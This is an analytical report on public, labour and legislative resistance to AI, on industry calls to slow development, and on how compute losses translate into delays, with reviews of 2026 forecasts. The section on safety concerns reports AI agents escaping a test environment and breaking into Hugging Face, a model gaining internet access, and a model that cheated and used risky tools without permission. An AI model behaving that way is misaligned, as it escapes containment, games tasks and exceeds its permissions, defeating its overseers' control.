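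About half of American adults never use a chatbot. In Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), *Why don't people use chatbots?*, 60 percent of these non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54 percent cited privacy concerns and 45 percent cited inaccuracy. Two-thirds of non-users, or about a third of all adults, said they were unlikely to start within a year. The survey offered only five possible reasons, none of which was moral objection to AI, so it can't show how many people avoid chatbots on principle.

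Many people who expect to keep avoiding AI may change their minds. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025.

### Automation at East Coast ports

A union can sometimes refuse AI on behalf of a whole industry. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers at American ports from Maine to Texas, went on strike over pay and automation. They went back to work three days later, after employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, but the two sides did not settle the automation dispute until January 2025.

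The new contract runs until September 30, 2030. Like the previous contract, it bans fully automated terminals and any equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated machines, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves while a worker supervises on a screen, but they must first agree on staffing with the union. Employers also reportedly promised to hire at least one worker for each crane they add. Together, the two contracts block full automation from 2018 to 2030.

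Ports elsewhere kept automating. Rotterdam opened an automated terminal in 1993, and Qingdao and Shanghai opened highly automated ones in 2017. On the American West Coast, a different union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and employers have since automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

The East Coast union is in a strong position because a ship bound for Savannah can't easily unload in Rotterdam. The employers may have given up less than it seems. A 2018 McKinsey survey found that automated ports had operating costs 15 to 35 percent lower than before, but productivity was also 7 to 15 percent lower. Most port automation also uses older technology than today's AI models. The contract still shows how workers can keep AI out, because its ban would apply even to a crane that a future model could operate perfectly.

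### Robotaxis in New York

New York State has required drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel since 1971, which rules out cars with nobody in them. Companies can test self-driving cars if a licensed driver is ready to take over. In August 2025, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, received permission to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and downtown Brooklyn on those terms.

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. Taxi drivers' organizations opposed the plan, and Hochul withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature. The existing restriction on these services had been merely out of date for most of its history, and keeping it became a deliberate choice only in 2026.

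In other places, Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 by February 2026, in cities including Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. New York's refusal therefore kept Waymo out of a very large market but did not stop it from improving its cars.

San Francisco's city government also objected to robotaxis but could not stop them, because in California state agencies make the decision. In August 2023, over the city's objections, the state's utilities commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for rides at any hour. Cruise's downfall began two months later, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had withheld information about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December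 2024. Waymo continued to expand in San Francisco.

### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with immediate effect. Under the state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and a company that offers it through AI faces fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist, make treatment decisions or detect clients' emotions.

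The Illinois law blocked Ash, an app designed for mental health support, among other products. People who tried to use it there saw a message asking them to complain to their legislators. Ash's maker argued that the law had banned specialized apps while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an interest in saying so, but the law does treat the two differently. It covers services that claim to provide therapy, so an Illinois resident can still discuss depression with ChatGPT.

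In national figures from February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 10 percent of American adults used chatbots for emotional support and 20 percent for medical advice. Nobody has shown how much the Illinois law changed use within the state. Nevada passed a comparable ban in June 2025, but most states have not.

Licensing rules affect which tasks AI does more than whether an industry uses it. Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to hospitals, analyzed US Census Bureau survey data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent in early October 2026, while the share of all businesses rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. Health care is one of the most heavily licensed US industries, yet it adopted AI slightly faster than average.

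Patients may welcome rules that keep a professional involved. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3 percent wanted to rely on the AI alone, and 81 percent wanted both AI and a human. This preference limits how many jobs AI replaces but lets hospitals install the technology.

### The case that slow adoption is normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI would spread slowly even if nobody objected to it. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish inventing better methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organizations learning to use those products. They expect AI's main economic effects to take decades.

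When factories first adopted electricity, owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, which took about 40 years. Companies that add a chatbot to their existing routines may be at the same early stage.

Safety concerns are another ordinary cause of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported good accuracy, but independent researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After failures like this, a hospital that waits for outside tests is being careful rather than hostile to AI.

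Surveys of businesses mostly fit this account, because many companies have adopted AI but few use it heavily. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Most of their companies used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, described in ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), found a similar gap between trying AI and fully integrating it. Those businesses had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training program, so they aren't typical.

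The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the Bureau's results down by company size.

| Source | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | All US businesses, early October 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Willison | US businesses with at least 250 employees, average of six surveys to October 2026 | Same | 40.7% |
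| Gallup | US employees, August 2026 | At work, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup | Same | At work, daily | 16% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Companies in four countries | Active use | 69% |
| ANI | Small businesses from the Goldman Sachs program, August 2026 | Any use | 86% |
| ANI | Same | Full integration into core operations | 15% |

Different figures in this table could support the claim that AI is everywhere or that hardly anyone uses it. Trends are more informative, if the survey question stays the same. In September 2025 a widely shared chart of Census Bureau data showed use by large companies falling from about 14 to 12 percent, which looked like the start of a decline. The bureau then broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Under the new question, use by large companies rose from about 30 percent in February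 2026 to about 40 percent in October. The old and new figures aren't comparable, but there is no sign of a continuing decline. Because of an executive order, the bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which could affect the results again.

AI may also need less reorganization than electricity did. OpenAI's "dots", agents introduced in September 2026, read a user's existing email and calendar and browse ordinary websites on their own remote computer, so a company doesn't have to rebuild its software for them. Users have to confirm every payment a dot makes, so trust still limits what people let it do.

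This is a serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale, but a weaker one to their explanation of the delay so far. AI has spread quickly to a quarter of American businesses, but most executives have not yet seen it change their results.

### Telling resistance from slow adoption

Low use of AI can result from slow adoption or from resistance, but the two should respond differently to better tools, different laws and the passage of time.

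| What to compare | If adoption is merely slow | If people are resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Use before and after better tools or training | Use rises | Use changes little |
| Similar places with different laws | Use is similar | Use drops sharply at the border |
| People who hold out | AI doesn't help much with their work | They object even where it would help |
| Use over several years | The gap closes gradually | The gap lasts as long as the ban or contract |

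Robotaxis in New York clearly fit the right-hand column, since Waymo runs a large business in other big cities but has none there. The ports fit it less well, because automation might not have been worthwhile at every terminal. The Illinois law stopped specialized apps, but people could have the same kind of conversation with a general chatbot.

Resistance among office workers is harder to classify. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees from February 2026. Among those who never used the AI their employer provided, 46 percent said they preferred to work as they already did, 43 percent had ethical objections, 43 percent worried about privacy or security and 39 percent didn't think AI could help with their work. Ethical objections are common enough to matter, but some employees gave more than one reason, so one can't conclude that everyone with an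 ethical objection would start using AI without it.

People who use AI occasionally mentioned privacy almost as often as those who refuse it, at 38 percent, but only 25 percent had ethical objections and 22 percent doubted that AI could help. Ethical objections and doubts about usefulness therefore seem to distinguish the two groups, while privacy worries do not. The objections and doubts may be connected, since refusing a tool on principle is easier for someone who has little use for it.

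Management seems to strongly affect how much employees use AI. Among employees who strongly agreed that AI fitted well into their existing systems, 88 percent used it at least a few times a week, compared with 55 percent of the rest. Part of this gap probably arises because AI fits best into jobs where it is most useful, but its size suggests that ordinary organizational problems account for much of the low use in offices. An employer could test this by improving the tools in randomly chosen departments and checking whether the objectors there started to use them.

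### Attempts to slow development

None of these restrictions stops a laboratory from training a better model, but some members of Congress want to restrict development directly. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The bill would initially cover models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less, so the bill as written could miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

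In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers, which would limit compute. Pointer reported in October that both parties had proposed a range of AI measures but none was likely to advance soon, because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. Voters may be partly to blame for the lack of progress, because they don't reward either party on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither.

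The most prominent calls to slow AI development in 2026 came from the industry itself. In his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him within days. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help slow automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

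Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law, since competitors that agree to slow down might be breaking it. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Some of the legal pressure on the laboratories therefore comes from customers who want AI to improve faster.

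### Public pressure or safety concerns?

The leaders' stated reasons mostly concerned how their own systems behaved. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that in 2023 Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He later came to think that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially.

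The timing supports this explanation. Pew's measure of public concern was as high in 2023, when Amodei opposed slowing down, as in 2026, when he supported it, but the models' capabilities and behavior had changed. Public opinion may still have played some part. In late July Altman said developers might need to slow down to let society catch up. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible.

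OpenAI's two pauses also followed problems with its models, and together lasted less than a month. In August it stopped some reinforcement learning for about two weeks. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, says the model strayed from instructions too often, tended to cheat and sometimes used risky outside tools without asking permission. A cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out the next day, and a stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

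Some resistance comes from the people who build AI. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years pretraining models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Both objected to how the companies were competing to develop AI, which is different from the social stigma that Geoffrey Miller expected to drive researchers out. Two resignations are also far too few to slow a laboratory.

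The calls for a slowdown have had little visible effect so far. ETV Bharat notes that Amodei published his essay while METR was studying Anthropic, and METR still concluded that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks after the study ended, so the effect won't show until 2027.

### Money, China and federal power

Companies now tell investors that a backlash against AI could hurt them, but investors have kept buying. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* quotes SpaceX's warning in its prospectus that governments might restrict AI if people come to see it as "significantly disruptive to society". Prospectuses list many unlikely risks, partly to protect companies from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects restrictions.

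People inside the industry also have a strong financial reason to continue. About 600 OpenAI employees recently sold stock worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in its latest quarter, and OpenAI's is about $10 billion a quarter. Samsung workers who threatened to strike in 2026 wanted a larger share of the profits from AI chips, not an end to their production. Samsung's shares rose when the two sides settled.

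President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. Amodei also takes the competition seriously and has warned that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian governments. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

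The federal government could also override state restrictions. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other agencies to consider withholding some funds from states whose laws the administration finds burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

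A broad federal law against state AI regulation could end the Illinois ban on AI therapy. New York's rule about steering wheels would be harder to override because it is a traffic law that does not mention AI, though Congress could pass a separate law on self-driving cars. The dockworkers' ban is part of a private contract, so the law against state AI regulation would leave it in force until 2030.

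## How much delay these limits could cause

How long a loss of compute delays a laboratory depends on how fast its compute is growing. A laboratory that more than doubles its compute every year can lose a tenth of it and regain its old level within two months. A lasting fall in the growth rate does much more harm, because the delay grows for as long as the slower growth continues.

### A single loss and a lasting slowdown

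Suppose a laboratory's compute multiplies by g every year. It permanently loses a fraction f of that compute, then keeps growing at the same rate. It regains its old level after d years, when

(1 − f) × g<sup>d</sup> = 1

Solving for d gives the delay:

d = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

Every later level of compute also arrives d years late. Epoch AI's estimates imply that g was about 2.2 for OpenAI up to 2025 and about 4 for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If a laboratory's budget stopped growing, its g would be about 1.5 from better chips alone, according to the hardware estimate that Genewein and colleagues use.

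| Compute lost | Delay at 4-fold growth | Delay at 2.2-fold growth | Delay at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 25% | 2.5 months | 4.4 months | 8.5 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 10.5 months | 20.5 months |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that the laboratory can't speed up its purchases to make up for the loss, and that the loss doesn't change what investors will pay for next. They also measure when compute reaches a given level, not when AI reaches a given ability.

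The American data centers canceled in the first nine months of 2026 made up roughly 3 to 4 percent of the capacity that developers had planned but not started. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year, losing 4 percent of it causes a delay of less than three weeks.

When compute grows more slowly, the delay depends on how much more compute is needed. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, multiplying it by M takes ln(M)/ln(g) years. A tenfold increase takes 2.9 years at 2.2-fold annual growth and 5.7 years at 1.5-fold, a delay of 2.8 years. For a hundredfold increase, the delay is 5.5 years. If growth slows to 1.5-fold for only one year and then returns to 2.2-fold, a laboratory has 32 percent less compute than it would have had, and the delay is just under six months.

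Better methods shorten these delays. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year while compute grows 2.2-fold, so effective compute grows 6.6-fold. Losing half the compute then causes a delay of 4.4 months, compared with 10.5 months if methods didn't improve. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes 1.5 years instead of 1.2.

This assumes that researchers keep finding improvements just as quickly with fewer chips to experiment on. In Whitfill and colleagues' compute-slowdown model, progress in methods instead slows in proportion to compute, so the tenfold increase would take about 2.4 years.

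The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the delay that poor explainability could cause. If Anthropic rejected a method that would have doubled its efficiency but made its models too hard to monitor, the effect would be the same as losing half its compute, a delay of about 4.4 months at these growth rates. It would recover some of that time if it later learned to monitor such models.

### How limits combine

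Adding up the delays from each limit usually overstates the total, because many of them overlap. If a data center's chips take 12 months to arrive, its building takes 24 months and its grid connection takes 36, it opens after 36 months. A lawsuit that holds up construction by nine months would not change the opening date, because the finished building would otherwise have stood idle for a year waiting for its grid connection.

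The same lawsuit could delay the project by the full nine months if the utility put only approved sites in its queue, because the developer would have to win the case before the 36-month wait for power could begin. Whether local opposition adds to the delay from a power shortage can therefore depend on the utility's rules.

Opposition causes more delay when it lengthens every project than when it holds up only one. Suppose a laboratory expands 2.2-fold at each step, each step takes a year, and investors wait for one step to finish before they fund the next. If permits and lawsuits add three months to every step, annual growth falls from 2.2-fold to about 1.9-fold, and a tenfold increase takes almost nine months longer. A three-month delay to a single project would delay that increase by three months at most.

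When compute is growing slowly, losing some of it also causes a longer delay. By the table above, losing a quarter of its compute sets a laboratory back 4.4 months if that compute grows 2.2-fold a year and 8.5 months if it grows 1.5-fold. Canceling the same number of data centers would therefore cause a longer delay if a shortage of chips or money had already slowed growth.

The delays from limits on compute and methods add up, because effective compute is the product of compute and the efficiency of the methods. A laboratory that loses 20 percent of its compute and 20 percent of its efficiency is left with 64 percent of its effective compute. If effective compute grows 6.6-fold a year, each loss alone causes a delay of 1.4 months, and the two together cause a delay of 2.8 months.

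### How a limit on deployment reaches the laboratory

A laboratory can train a model and use it for research without customers, so a ban on AI therapy or driverless taxis doesn't slow its experiments at first. When chips are scarce, weak demand might even speed up research, because the laboratory could move chips from serving customers to training.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, points out that the returns on better AI depend on people adopting it and benefiting from it. If productivity gains are slow to appear, investment could weaken, which could later slow AI progress.

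Suppose a laboratory rents all its compute, paying half the bill from revenue and half with investors' money. If resistance reduces its revenue by a fifth, its compute falls by a tenth, which delays it by 1.6 months if compute otherwise grows 2.2-fold a year. But investors may take the lost sales as a sign that AI will never earn what they hoped. If they withdraw half their money, the laboratory loses 35 percent of its compute in total, and the delay grows to 6.6 months. The investors' reaction causes most of the delay in this example, and it is the hardest part to predict.

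Deployment may not slow even if AI progress does. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which investment in computing hardware stops growing. Better chips and more efficient software would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for in 2026, even without further breakthroughs at the frontier.

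That estimate could prove too generous. Companies that face adversaries, such as those defending networks against hackers, may need the newest models no matter how cheap older ones become. Laboratories could also spend much of the extra compute on research rather than on customers.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths for AI up to 2030, based on evidence from before November 2025. Among other measures, they project the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 50 percent success by mid-2030.

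| Scenario | What happens to the length of tasks | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Keeps doubling at the current pace | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

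The slow scenario implies a long delay. If the first doubling takes seven months, five doublings take 63 months instead of 35.

In the stalled scenario, current methods reach fundamental limits and nobody finds a new method as important as the transformer. Larger models or more training in reasoning might stop helping, developers might run out of compute or data, or investment might collapse. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at around 500 knots. In the slow scenario, the easy discoveries are gone, returns to scale are lower than developers hoped, and unforeseen shortages of money, infrastructure, energy or data hold back growth.

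Both scenarios could also result from "public caution" or government policy, whether or not the government meant to slow AI. In this framework, resistance can therefore cause a complete stall even without a technical obstacle. The listed causes do not include explainability.

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slow and continued progress, though all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

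The stalled scenario was out of date for software almost immediately. It allows 4 hours for 2030, but even the bottom of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, was above that. Progress could still plateau later, at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that it could be rapid until 2027 and then halt.

### Britain's "Slow Burn"

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also considers a slowdown, but even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026.

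In the "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows after 2028 because of scarce compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data on specialized work. AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but still struggles with open-ended tasks. A fall in the market for AI companies in 2028 temporarily reduces economic growth.

In the scenario, social resistance mainly limits deployment. Populist parties campaign against AI, some organizations decide not to adopt it, and hospitals, schools and courts avoid certain uses. Worries about reliability and legal liability also limit deployment, so AI adds very little to the economy.

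The Government Office for Science treats explainability as part of security, and Slow Burn, the slowest scenario in the set, scores 4 out of 5 for security. AI therefore mostly behaves as intended in the slowest scenario, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that poor explainability will cause the slowdown.

Another scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same low capability score but wider adoption. War and other conflicts disrupt the supply of chips, and businesses turn to cheap models that anyone can download, so the leading developers lose value in 2028. This sets off a wider fall in the market, even though the public is happy to use AI.

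The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can use the scenarios to test their own policies. The scenarios therefore omit an important effect of resistance, which is government intervention. The office says that public trust could be one of the biggest influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to such intervention.

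### A superhuman researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than give it up and employ the best human team in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

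METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds more than anything else. They calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which even the most aggressive forecaster among them had considered less than 4 percent likely by then. They then used several methods to estimate a date. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028.

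The full model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets the amount of effective compute that each milestone requires, so slower growth in compute would push the dates back. The simpler methods extend recent trends, on the assumption that the growth in compute behind those trends will continue.

Explainability causes no delay in the forecast. Lifland and colleagues think companies are unprepared to align a superhuman AI researcher with human intentions, but they give this as a reason to pause development, not to expect a later date.

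Their prediction for 2027 also depends on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a treaty or an agreement between laboratories to pause would not prove it wrong. It is less clear whether this exception covers a hundred towns turning down data centers because of noise and water use, since they could slow AI without intending to.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He agrees that joint action by laboratories or governments would delay its arrival, but doesn't estimate by how much.

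According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That shift of more than a year is larger than the 10.5-month delay that losing half its compute would cause for a laboratory whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year. The effect of a moderate shortage would therefore be hard to detect from the forecasts alone.

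### An expert panel's later date

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster said 2047.

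These dates are not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's, because the milestone is different. To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

The last two conditions depend on deployment as well as technical progress. A chip shortage that kept prices high, or a government that blocked the release, could delay the panel's AGI even if a laboratory had already built a capable enough system.

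Panelists could decide how much weight to give shortages, poor explainability or public hostility. The survey asked them what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but the published summary doesn't include their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked about some of these obstacles separately. For example, its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question on the chance that a major government restricts the release of a model.

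The panel may be too cautious about technical progress. Its median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated this length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

An earlier survey of the panel had the opposite problem, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). It asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The institute then reported the predicted shares as the probabilities respondents gave to each scenario. The critic considered even the slow scenario extremely aggressive. Respondents who expected progress to stall had no option for that view, so the survey can't show how many there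 were.

### Do forecasters leave out resistance?

Geoffrey Miller's complaint that most forecasters overlook a public backlash is only partly true of the major forecasts published in 2026.

| Forecast | Compute limits | Explainability | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, stalled and slow scenarios | Included | Not a listed cause | Included, as public caution or policy |
| UK, "Slow Burn" | Included, after 2028 | Only as part of the security score | Included as a limit on adoption, without UK policy |
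| AI Futures Project | Included in the full model | Not treated as a limit | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Left to panelists, apart from the cost condition | Left to panelists | Left to panelists |

Miller's criticism fits the technical forecasts best. Genewein and colleagues explicitly leave legal and regulatory constraints out of their report. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a backlash would have an effect only if it reduced spending on compute. Researchers who want to know what is technically possible can reasonably set resistance aside, but readers can easily mistake the result for a prediction of what will happen.

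The two government-oriented reports do include social resistance, contrary to Miller's claim, but neither estimates how likely it is or how many months it would add. They therefore provide no figure for adjusting the AI Futures Project's dates to account for a backlash.
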